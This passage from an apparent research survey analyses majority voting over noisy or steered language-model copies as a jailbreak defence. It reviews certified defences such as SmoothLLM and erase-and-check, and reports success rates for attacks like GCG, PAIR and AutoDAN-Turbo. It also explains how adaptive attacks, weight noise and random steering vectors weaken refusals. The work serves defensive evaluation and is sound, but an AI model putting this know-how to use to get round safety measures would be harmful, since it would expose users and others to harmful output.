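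### Condorcet's two assumptions

The formula for V_k(p) underlies Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* assumes that voters are independent, equally accurate, and each right more than half the time. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

Independence and accuracy above one half are each plausible for perturbed copies, but not at the same time. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich, 2008) illustrates this with a criminal court. In a single trial, the judges' votes can be independent, because the evidence and everything else that influences them jointly is fixed. But nobody knows whether the judges are likely to be right, since the evidence may be misleading. Across all trials, judges are probably right more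 often than not, but their votes are not independent. If 99 of 100 judges were wrong, the evidence was probably misleading, so the last judge was probably wrong too.

Copies of a model share the trained weights and the prompt, and differ only in their noise. Drawing the noise separately for each copy makes their failures independent on a given prompt, more reliably than any rule could for human judges, but p(x) can still be one half or more. Over a collection of prompts, the average failure share may well be far below one half, but failures are correlated between copies. If 99 of 100 copies write the phishing email, the hundredth very probably will too, even though its noise is independent of theirs.

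### Four ways to fail 4.6% of the time

Suppose single copies fail on 4.6% of prompts on average, a figure taken from an experiment with steered models. The failure rate of a vote is the average of V_k(p(x)) over the prompts, and it depends on how the failures are spread across them.

If every prompt breaks 4.6% of copies, a five-copy vote fails only 0.09% of the time, about a fiftieth of the single-copy rate. If instead 4.6% of prompts break every copy and the rest break none, the vote fails 4.6% of the time regardless of the number of copies. Voting raises the failure rate if 7.7% of prompts each break 60% of copies and the rest break none. Single copies still fail about 4.6% of the time, since 0.077 × 0.6 is about 0.046, but a five-copy vote fails on 5.2% of prompts and a very large one on 7.7%.

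Real failure shares probably take many values between these extremes. The beta distribution is a convenient model for them. Its density at p is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and its mean is α/(α + β). If two copies answer the same randomly chosen prompt, the correlation between their failures is 1/(α + β + 1). Setting α to 0.184 and β to 3.816 gives a mean of 0.046 and a correlation of 0.2. About 58% of prompts then have a failure share below 0.01, and 0.7% have a share above 0.5.

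| How the failures are spread | One copy fails | Two copies both fail | Five-copy vote fails | Very large vote fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has p(x) = 0.046 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Beta distribution, correlation 0.2 | 4.6% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 4.6% of prompts break every copy | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 7.7% of prompts break 60% of copies | 4.6% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 7.7% |

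With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the beta model gives a failure rate of 3.7% for five copies and 3.4% for a very large vote, so voting removes only about a quarter of the failures. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which has three different language models vote on trading decisions, uses the same kind of correlation model. It proves that when each voter is right with probability p above one half, the accuracy of a three-way majority falls from 3p² − 2p³ to p as the correlation rises from 0 to 1. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a different model of correlation and also finds that enlarging the committee cannot bring the error rate below a certain level.

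If single copies fail 4.6% of the time on average, a vote over a very large number of copies could fail on anywhere from 0% to just under 9.2% of prompts. The rate approaches the upper limit when every prompt that causes failures does so in barely more than half of the copies. Voting can therefore at most double the failure rate, but the single-copy average does not show whether it will do that or remove nearly every failure.

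The copies in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles* differ only in their random sampling, but one result is close to the third row of the table. Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model extract a measure of heart function from surgical reports. Single answers and the vote were both right 94% of the time. If every report had a 6% failure share, even five copies would have cut the error rate to about 0.2%, so most of the errors must have come from reports that the model got wrong nearly every time. On another item, the severity of a leaking heart valve, voting raised accuracy from 70% to 74%.

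### Hard inputs and redundant software

Engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when they wanted to make flight-control software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the outputs. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, described each input by the proportion of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. This proportion corresponds to p(x), with programmers in place of draws of noise.

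They proved that the expected failure rate of a vote is the average of V_k over the inputs. They also proved that two versions fail independently on a randomly chosen input only if the proportion is the same for practically every input. Otherwise, writing μ for the average failure share,

P(both fail) = μ² + Var(p(x))

The first term is the value under independence, and the variance adds to it. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails with probability 0.5, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. The tosses are independent under either condition, but the first result is evidence about which condition holds. Similarly, in the beta example, one copy's failure raises the probability that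 a second copy fails on the same prompt from 4.6% to about 24%, because it suggests that the prompt is hard.

This variance can matter a lot even when no input comes near the dividing line. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, single programs fail on 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. If the programs failed independently, a five-program vote would reduce failures by a factor of more than 100,000. The actual factor is about 100, and it takes 17 programs to reach the reliability that five would have if they failed independently. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a related effect when a model makes repeated attempts at a set of problems. On each problem, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over problems falls much more slowly because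 a few problems have tiny success rates.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own failure share for every input, p_A(x) and p_B(x), and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = μ_A μ_B + Cov(p_A(x), p_B(x))

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would. Eckhardt and Lee's model fits copies with the same kind and amount of noise, while Littlewood and Miller's fits a panel that mixes embedding noise with weight noise or uses several steering vectors. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance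 in a real application, but they still recommend mixing methods of equal quality when the system fails only if every version fails.

Majority votes do not automatically share this advantage, as Littlewood and colleagues warn. For example, there could be three steering vectors and three rare kinds of prompt that each make up 1% of traffic. The first vector makes the model fail on kinds 1 and 2, the second on kinds 2 and 3, and the third on kinds 1 and 3. Each steered copy fails on 2% of traffic, and any two fail together on only 1%. But each kind makes two of the three copies fail, so the vote fails on 3% of traffic, compared with 2% for three copies with the same vector.

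### When more copies make the vote worse

Eckhardt and Lee give a condition under which voting cannot raise the average failure rate. Any range of failure shares above one half must be no more common than its mirror image below one half. For example, shares between 0.55 and 0.65 must be no more common than shares between 0.35 and 0.45. Jury theorists later arrived at nearly the same condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem in which voters are more often competent than not, and accuracy improves as voters are added but stays below certainty. Accuracy approaches the proportion of cases in which the circumstances favour the right answer, plus half the proportion in which they favour neither answer.

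Every beta distribution with a mean below one half meets this condition, so anyone who fits one to test results assumes that voting does no harm. That assumption needs checking, because *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) measured how often each of a set of harmful requests succeeded over repeated attempts and found that no single beta distribution fitted the results. Some requests succeeded nearly every time, while a long tail of others rarely succeeded.

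When the condition fails, a vote can improve at first and then get worse as copies are added. Suppose 80% of prompts have a failure share of 0.2 and the other 20% have one of 0.55. A single copy fails 27% of the time, a 15-copy vote about 13%, and a very large vote 20%. The first few copies remove most failures on the easy prompts. Further copies help little there, while the hard prompts keep getting worse, though slowly because their failure share is close to one half. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula for the best number of votes in such two-group cases, which gives 15 here. It also reports the same rise and fall in accuracy when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions several times and took a vote. GPT-3.5 is old, but the arithmetic applies to any model with a similar mixture of questions.

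### The failures that remain

Voting is very good at removing scattered failures, which can themselves be dangerous. Suppose a prompt has a failure share of 0.05 and an attacker sends it 50 times to a system that draws fresh noise each time. The attacker has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once against single copies, but only about a 6% chance against a five-copy vote. Voting can also help when failures are correlated, as they are in redundant software. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions clearly did not fail independently, yet three-version votes were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. Some three-version systems, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

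After a large vote, almost all the remaining failures are on prompts with p(x) near or above one half. Suppose one prompt in 2,000 breaks every copy and all the others have a failure share of 0.0455, for an average of 4.6%. A test of 300 prompts on single copies would find about 14 failures. A 51-copy vote removes almost all failures except those on the prompts that break every copy. The true failure rate falls to 0.05%, and the same test has an 86% chance of finding no failures.

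An operator can't detect these failures from the copies' agreement either. On an ordinary prompt in this example, at least one of five copies fails about 21% of the time, so the panel is visibly split. On the worst prompts all five agree, so an operator who treats agreement as confidence will trust these answers more than the ordinary ones. Dietrich similarly argues that when the evidence strongly favors one verdict, judges are very likely to agree, but they may all be very likely right or all very likely wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that when nine language-model judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independence would have implied 99.99%.

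In this sense, a vote hides tail failures. People may take a low failure rate and a unanimous panel as evidence that there are no prompts with p(x) close to 1. The vote does not make failures on these prompts more common, and the prompts are as likely to appear in a test set as before. One that does appear may even be easier to recognise, since it no longer sits among a dozen accidental failures. For prompts with failure shares between one half and about 0.9, the vote makes failure more frequent, but a substantial minority of a large panel will usually disagree with the majority.

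### What a clean test can establish

If a vote handles n test prompts without a failure, the Clopper-Pearson bound puts its true failure rate below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. A test of 300 prompts without a failure therefore shows only that the vote fails less than about 1% of the time. Littlewood and colleagues report that 99% confidence in a rate below 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, and the same confidence in a rate below 1 in 10,000 requires 46,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind for the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor.

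Majority voting can at most double the failure rate of single copies, so a test of single copies also gives an upper limit on the vote's failure rate. If single copies show no failures on 300 prompts, that limit is about 2%. Testing the vote directly on the same number of prompts gives a tighter limit.

Running more copies on the same prompts does not replace testing more prompts. Running a thousand copies on each of 100 prompts produces 100,000 answers, but if one prompt in 10,000 breaks every copy, the test set has only a 1% chance of containing such a prompt. The tester needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

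All of these bounds assume that the test prompts are a random sample of those the system will receive in use. Littlewood and colleagues stress that testers cannot use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. An attacker creates a different environment, so a test with no failures on ordinary traffic gives no bound on how often the attacker will succeed.

The most useful result to publish is the number of copies that fail on each test prompt. Anyone can then estimate how a vote of any size would perform and see which prompts make more than half the copies fail. Running two copies per prompt is a useful first step that takes little compute. The rate at which both fail shows the variance of p(x), but it isn't enough to predict how a majority vote will perform. In the last row of the 4.6% table, both copies fail on 2.8% of prompts. The same would happen if 2.7%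 of prompts made every copy fail and all others had a failure share of about 0.019. A very large vote would fail 7.7% of the time in the table's case and 2.7% in the alternative.

Ten copies per prompt are enough to identify prompts that make nearly all copies fail or almost none, but not to reliably classify prompts with a failure share near one half. If a prompt's failure share is 0.6, fewer than half of the copies will fail about 17% of the time with ten copies and about 2% of the time with a hundred. Testers can save effort by starting with ten copies on every prompt and running a hundred only where the result is close. If the deployed system uses a fixed panel, they should also test that panel, since five particular copies may do much better or worse on a prompt than p(x) suggests.

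## Published guarantees against jailbreaks that rest on voting

Most guarantees for language models concern votes over altered prompts to an unchanged model. These votes are still the closest tests of voting over perturbed copies, because both methods judge responses and count votes in the same way. Altering the text also changes the embeddings that enter the model, so it adds coarse noise at the input.

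Some of these guarantees hold for every prompt in a stated set, whatever the attacker does. Others hold only for attacks that react to noise in a certain way, and the evidence that attacks react this way comes from a sample of them.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) aims to stop Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of nonsense characters to append to a harmful request so that a model complies. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests against Vicuna and about half against Llama 2, both open models from 2023. But randomly changing a tenth of a string's characters could bring the success rate below 1%.

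SmoothLLM changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each of its N copies of the prompt. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because an attack string may be anywhere in it or absent. The method can insert characters, replace scattered ones or replace one continuous block. The attack succeeds only if the judge classifies more than half of the answers as jailbreaks, so a tie counts as a successful defence.

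Let α be the chance that one altered copy of the prompt does not jailbreak the model, which is 1 minus the prompt's failure share. The defence succeeds with probability D, the binomial probability that at least half of the N copies do not jailbreak the model. With ten copies and α at 0.8, D is 99.4%. With ten copies and α at 0.4, D is 37%, of which 20 percentage points come from five-to-five ties. If α stays at 0.4, increasing the number of copies to 50 lowers D to about 10%.

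To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack string is k-unstable, meaning that it fails if k or more of its characters change and works otherwise. Then α is the chance that at least k of the random replacements land in the string and alter it. For the attacks on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. If SmoothLLM replaces a tenth of the prompt, or 16 characters, about nine of the replacements land in the string on average. If the string fails after eight changes, α is about 0.78 and the defence succeeds with a probability of 99%. If it takes ten changes, α drops to about 0.39 and the probability of success to about 34%.

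Robey and colleagues call the formula a certificate, but it is weaker than the certificates of randomized smoothing. It gives the success rate against a string whose k is already known, and does not limit what an attacker can do within some distance of a prompt. An operator who receives a prompt does not know k, and an attacker can look for a string with a larger k.

In experiments with more than six copies and scattered replacements, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG, the attack it was built to stop, to below 1% on both models. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary prose until the target complies, halving the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. PAIR's prompts contain no fragile string, so there is little reason to expect a small k.

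They also report a large gain from a single extra query. With two copies and scattered replacements, GCG's success rate on Vicuna was 13.9%. But under the rule for ties, the defence fails only if both copies fail. Since either copy can block the attack alone, the result is weak evidence about majority voting.

The defense requires N queries for every prompt, and it lowers answer quality somewhat because the model answers an altered version of the prompt. With 20 copies of the prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a commonsense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

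The guarantee also depends on the judge, since D is the probability of returning an answer the judge marks as safe. If six of ten copies refuse, four comply, and the judge wrongly marks one of the four as safe, the system picks at random from seven answers and has a one-in-seven chance of returning the harmful one. Robey and colleagues found the opposite error. When they changed 20% of the characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and several common judges count that reply as a jailbreak.

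SmoothLLM's developers tested an adaptive attack, using a simplified version of the defence that GCG could optimise against, and found it no stronger than the ordinary attack. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) later reported less favourable results from optimising 20-token strings against the complete system defended by SmoothLLM. These attacks succeeded on 32% to 38% of 50 harmful requests, depending on the model. The judge only looks for stock refusal phrases, so some of these successes may be confused answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues nevertheless expect the true vulnerability to be greater, because random noise makes it hard to measure whether an attack is improving.

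### Fitting the assumption to observed attacks

*Towards Realistic Guarantees*, from November 2025, tested whether attacks stop working after k character changes and found that they do not. On Llama 2, the success rate of GCG strings fell gradually as more characters changed. For scattered replacements it roughly followed 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which levels off at 1.3%. The fitted curve for replaced blocks levelled off at 4.3%.

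The paper therefore calls a string (k, ε)-unstable if it succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more of its characters have changed. Setting ε to zero recovers the part of the original assumption that the guarantee needs. The lower bound on α becomes (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k changes land in the string.

In a worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed 95% of the time and accepts an ε of 0.05. On the fitted curve, the attack's success rate drops below 5% at six changed characters, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters. At least six of those changes land in the attack string 97.8% of the time, so α is at least 0.93. The paper recommends ten copies. On these numbers, two copies would already succeed 99.5% of the time because of the rule for ties, and ten would fail on about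 one attempt in 50,000.

That last figure is too optimistic, because ε describes a single string while the curve is an average over many. An average of 5% could mean that every string survives 5% of the time, or that one string in twenty always survives and the others never do. In the second case, a ten-copy vote fails on 5% of attacks, more than 2,000 times as often as the calculation suggests. The curves flatten out at 1.3% and 4.3%, which fits either explanation, so one would need each string's survival rate to tell them apart.

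The guarantee covers only attacks that behave like those sampled, and only if the sampled attacks behave like one another. The threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the defence. Within those limits, the guarantee is more realistic than the original, and the paper acknowledges that each model and type of attack needs new measurements. For example, PAIR needs a higher k for the same ε.

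### Repairing the prompt after damaging it

Heavily damaged text is unlike a model's training data, so the model's response to it can be unpredictable. SemanticSmooth, a 2024 defence by Jiabao Ji and colleagues, avoids this by rewriting each copy of the prompt instead of corrupting it, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or translating. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method corrupts characters or words in each copy, then repairs the copy with one of seven operations, such as spelling correction or paraphrase, before passing it to the model. The system answers the original prompt if most of the responses accept the request, and returns one of the refusals if most refuse.

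Their results for Vicuna are below. The versions of SemanticSmooth and disrupt-and-rectify shown here use a small network, trained on jailbreaks and harmless prompts, to choose the rewriting operation. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack discovers and combines persuasion strategies.

| Defence | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
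| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Disrupt-and-rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Repair preserves most of the usefulness that SmoothLLM loses. Training the choice of operation seems to matter more than adding corruption. When the operation is chosen at random, the PAIR attack succeeds 42% of the time against SemanticSmooth and 36% against disrupt-and-rectify, so adding corruption lowers the success rate by six points. Training the choice lowers those two rates by 20 and 16 points respectively. Adapting PAIR to the disrupt-and-rectify defence raised its success rate only from 20% to 22%. Running ten copies took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for one.

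The guarantee in the title comes from a theorem that applies to any vote over independently perturbed copies. To succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the vote's own failure rate, it is enough that

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N))

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. For ten copies and a 99% success rate, it requires an α of 0.98. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial formula shows that an α of about 0.78 is enough. For a 99.9% success rate with ten copies, the bound would require an α above 1, which is impossible.

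It is harder to show that α is high enough on an attacker's prompt. Lin and colleagues assume that α rises at least in proportion to the share q of the prompt that they disrupt, so that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast a quantity can change and does not guarantee that it changes. The argument that repair makes L larger is a plausible explanation of the results, but it is also unproven. PAIR's remaining 20% on Vicuna presumably consists mostly of prompts on which α stayed below one half, which the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

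### Dropping tokens at random

A certificate that covers every attack in a set must relate how the copies behave on the original prompt to how they behave on the altered one. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, from February 2026, does this by hiding tokens. Its method, certified semantic smoothing, keeps the developer's instructions and the chat template intact but shows each copy only a random subset of the user's tokens. It blocks attention to the others, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. Fine-tuning on such incomplete prompts teaches the model to handle the missing tokens.

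Suppose an attacker replaces r of the user's n tokens and each copy sees k of them (here k is simply a number of visible tokens). The share of copies that see none of the replacements is

ρ = C(n − r, k)/C(n, k)

These copies receive the same input as before, so their votes stay the same, but all the others might change. The winner's share can therefore fall by up to 1 − ρ and the loser's can rise by as much, so the result cannot change if the winner's lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ).

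This argument is sound and makes no assumption about how attacks behave. But the paper's theorem, and the algorithm that computes the radii, require a lead of only 1 − 2ρ, which is 1 less than the 2 − 2ρ in the proof. Requiring the larger lead removes most of the certificate. In the recommended setting, each copy receives 70% of the tokens, so a single replaced token reaches 70% of the copies, enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. The proof therefore certifies no replacements in this setting, while the paper reports a median radius of eight tokens.

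The table compares the reported radii with the largest radii the proof can support, assuming a long prompt and a practically unanimous vote. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens each copy sees | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
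| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

Even the mistaken formula does not give the reported numbers. With 100,000 copies, 99.9% confidence and 70% of tokens visible, it gives a radius of at most seven replacements, but another table in the paper lists an average radius of 14.6 for this setting. That table also lists accuracy on harmless questions as 94.1%, although the paper uses MMLU for both figures. The paper's definition of the attacker includes insertions and deletions, but its proof compares the prompts position by position, so it covers only replacements.

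The measured attack rates do not depend on the theorem. GCG's success rate against the Llama 3 model was 84.2% without the defence and 1.2% with it. This experimental evidence suggests that hiding tokens and fine-tuning help against known attacks.

An earlier method, self-denoised smoothing, also hides parts of the input but asks the language model to fill in the gaps before it classifies the text. Zhen Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. In the same comparison, it defended less well against GCG, which succeeded 18.9% of the time.

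### A worst-case certificate without a majority

Chen and colleagues reach the same bound for hidden tokens and apply it correctly. They smooth a detector, which is a language model instructed to say whether a prompt is harmful, so their certificate concerns an alarm about the prompt and does not depend on a judge of responses. In one version, each token is hidden with probability β. In another it is replaced by a random token with that probability. If a share p of the noisy copies raises the alarm on a harmful request, then after any d token replacements the hiding version still has at least

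p − (1 − β^d)

of its copies raising it. This holds for every choice of replacement, and nobody can improve it without knowing more about the detector than p.

In their main test β is 0.1. Even if every copy flags the original request, the lower bound on the share that still flag it is 0.1 after one token is replaced and 0.01 after two. Even one replacement rules out a guaranteed majority, because 90% of copies see any given token. Chen and colleagues therefore flag a request when the share of copies flagging it exceeds 0.000046, or about one in 22,000. With this threshold and random replacement, the GPT-4o detector had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on 50 harmful requests. They also certified SmoothLLM's character noise this way, with an average radius of 3.84 characters for the same detector. When they raised the threshold to one half in six test configurations, the average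 radius of both token methods fell to zero.

The low threshold requires many noisy copies. The paper used a million per prompt, and cutting this to 10,000 lowered the average radius only moderately, from about 1.6 to 1.4. But using fewer copies also makes an alarm easier to miss. If the true share of flagging copies is right at the threshold, an operator needs about 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing even one flag. The threshold was chosen so that the detector would tolerate a set of ordinary prompts, and the paper notes that results on those prompts are therefore not an independent estimate of false alarms in use.

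There is good reason not to expect a certified radius much larger than two tokens. Many harmful requests become harmless if someone replaces the dangerous verb and its object. From their own annotations, Chen and colleagues estimate that one can replace only about 2.12 tokens on average before some choice of replacements removes the harmful meaning. A detector with a much larger radius would also have to flag those harmless versions. Real jailbreaks usually add text rather than replace it, and the certificate does not cover insertions or deletions.

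The method for handling added text fixes the first ten tokens of the request, appends a block of padding, and counts replacements in everything after the fixed part. With β at 0.25, the average radius for a Llama 3 detector was 6.41 tokens under random replacement. On average, then, the guarantee holds if an attacker overwrites up to about six tokens in that region, far fewer than the 20 in a typical GCG string.

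Their framework could also certify the model's own responses, with a judge deciding whether each is safe. This would be the true worst-case version of SmoothLLM, but they consider it difficult in practice and leave it to future work.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtain a much larger certificate by dropping the vote. Their procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d. A safety filter checks the full prompt and each shortened version, and the procedure rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them as harmful. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter recognises the original request as harmful, the procedure also rejects every such attack on it.

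This makes the certified success rate easy to measure, because it is the share of plain harmful requests that the filter recognises. With Llama 2 as the filter, the share was 92% of 520 requests. A small classifier trained on 400 of those requests recognised all of the other 120, though that result alone is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2.5%. The guarantee depends on the filter as SmoothLLM's depends on the judge, but a researcher can test the filter on plain requests, without having to anticipate an attack.

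Kumar and colleagues also analyzed a rule that rejects a prompt only if the filter flags a majority of its versions as harmful. If an attacker appends a string of l tokens, l of the checked versions contain part of it, and the filter might pass all of them. Once l exceeds d/2, these versions can form a majority. With d set to 20, a vote could therefore certify strings of at most ten tokens, compared with 20 under the original rule. The vote's limit would usually be below ten, because a request that has lost its last words may no longer look harmful.

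For appended strings, the procedure requires d + 1 filter checks. If the attacker may insert one block anywhere, the number of checks also grows with the length of the prompt. Scattered insertions require the most checks, because the procedure must try every subset of up to d tokens. With the small classifier, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for a block of 30 tokens.

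More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues found that, with strings of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check passed at least 97% of safe prompts, but these were simple questions averaging about 14 tokens. Lin and colleagues tested it on more demanding instructions, and the share that Vicuna followed fell from 38.1% to 19.3%, about the same loss as with SmoothLLM. Some false alarms are unavoidable. If a user writes out a harmful request and then asks the model to refuse it and explain the danger, erase-and-check has to reject the prompt whenever the second part is short enough to erase.

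The certificate does not cover attacks that reword the request, because none of the shortened versions is then the original request. In Lin and colleagues' test on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 6% of the time and AutoDAN-Turbo 37%.

### What noise inside the model would need

The binomial formula and Lin and colleagues' theorem also apply to internal noise if the operator draws fresh noise for each copy, but the evidence about α does not carry over. GCG strings are fragile when their characters change, but this does not show that they are fragile when a model's weights change, since every copy still reads the complete string. One could measure how often attacks survive weight noise and fit a curve, as *Towards Realistic Guarantees* did for character changes. The result would again describe only the attacks in the sample, and it would need a separate survival rate for each attack.

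To extend a guarantee to every prompt in a set, the proofs by Chen and colleagues and for the token-dropping method rely on the overlap between what the copies receive under the original prompt and what they receive under the attacked one. Adding noise to the embeddings also creates an overlap, and the Gaussian theorem of Cohen and colleagues converts it into a radius within which the guarantee holds. Noise on hidden activations creates an overlap too if the layers below it have a proven sensitivity bound.

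Adding noise to the weights or using steering vectors creates no such overlap, because every copy still receives the attacker's full text. The vote count on the plain request therefore doesn't limit the share of copies that fail on an altered one, and a proof would have to use facts about the network itself. The proofs do work for an internal change that blocks attention to some of the prompt's tokens, but only because it has the same effect as hiding those tokens from the model.

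## How often a single noisy or steered copy becomes unsafe

A majority vote over many perturbed copies reliably refuses a harmful request only if a single copy refuses it more than half the time. Since 2025, several groups have measured how often one copy with disturbed activations or embeddings gives an unsafe answer. Most of them wanted to expose a weakness and none took a vote, but the copies they tested could be used in one. All the groups used open models released between 2023 and 2025, with at most 70 billion parameters.

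### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, drew 1,000 random directions and added each one separately to a model's activations while it read and answered a prompt. Each steered copy responded to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set with ten requests in each of ten categories. The copies used greedy decoding, and a judge model labelled each answer, for a total of 100,000 labelled answers per model.

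Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. When steered in a random direction, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time on average and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues chose a steering strength that left general ability nearly intact, and Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam fell by less than 1%. Llama complied with 13% of requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% of those about sexual content or economic harm. The first version of the paper reported compliance rates of 2% to 27% under random steering. The revised version reports 1% to 13%, so summaries based on the first version overstate the current result.

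People reviewed 100 answers that the judge had marked as harmful, one for each request, and disagreed with six. This review did not cover harmful answers that the judge had missed, so Korznikov and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound. The judge also counts incoherent text as safe.

Stronger steering makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests, up to a point. On a single request for bomb-making instructions, Llama's compliance rose to 18% at the highest strength tested. Falcon3 7B's compliance peaked at 3%, and stronger steering made its answers incoherent. When Korznikov and colleagues chose the strength that did the most harm, random directions made Llama 3.1 70B comply with about a quarter of the requests, so larger models are not necessarily more resistant to steering.

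They also tested 1,000 directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Llama's average compliance was again 4.6%. One of the most harmful features represents modal verbs such as "might", and steering with it made the model comply with 35 of the 100 requests. Another represents brand identity. An operator choosing vectors for a panel could not tell from these concepts that the features were harmful.

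Some of the steered answers began with a disclaimer but then gave the harmful content. A vote based only on the first few words would count such an answer as a refusal.

Shahani and Scheutz, in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (May 2025), report a similar pattern for random noise on activations. Harmful outputs rose by up to 27%, while the models' reasoning stayed largely intact. This result and the steady MMLU scores show that ability tests are a poor guide to safe noise levels, since an operator who raises the noise until accuracy begins to fall may already have weakened the refusals.

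### Noise at one layer at a time

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*. They tested 12 models on 100 requests from AdvBench, repeating the test with random noise added to each layer in turn. The table shows the share of requests that each of five of these models answered unsafely. The weakest layer is the one where noise led to the most unsafe answers.

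| Model | No noise | Noise at the weakest layer | Noise at one or more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 47% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 33% | 77% |

The last column is little help in predicting a majority vote because it counts a request as unsafe if noise in any one layer led to an unsafe answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each request was tried 32 times. The weakest-layer column describes a single copy, but its rates are somewhat inflated because Gu and colleagues picked the layer after seeing the results. The rates also vary with the random seed used to draw the noise. With two other seeds, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 56% and 65% of requests at its weakest layer.

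These rates are not directly comparable with the 4.6% that Korznikov and colleagues report in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Before any noise, the same Llama model failed on 18% of requests in Gu and colleagues' study and on none in *The Rogue Scalpel*. The requests differ, but the judges probably explain much of this gap. The judge in *The Rogue Scalpel* requires content that would help someone carry out the request. Gu and colleagues' judge has a looser definition of harm, and it agreed with human labels on only 79 of 100 sampled answers. The increase caused by noise is more informative than the level, and for Llama 3.1 8B it was 24 percentage points at the weakest layer. On a set of Arabic requests, it was only about five points.

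Gu and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to its original, safe answer. Noise greatly lowered that probability, which weakened the models' tendency to refuse even before their answers changed. The effect accumulated as the noisy model generated more text, and longer responses were unsafe more often, which is a reason to limit how many tokens the noisy copies generate.

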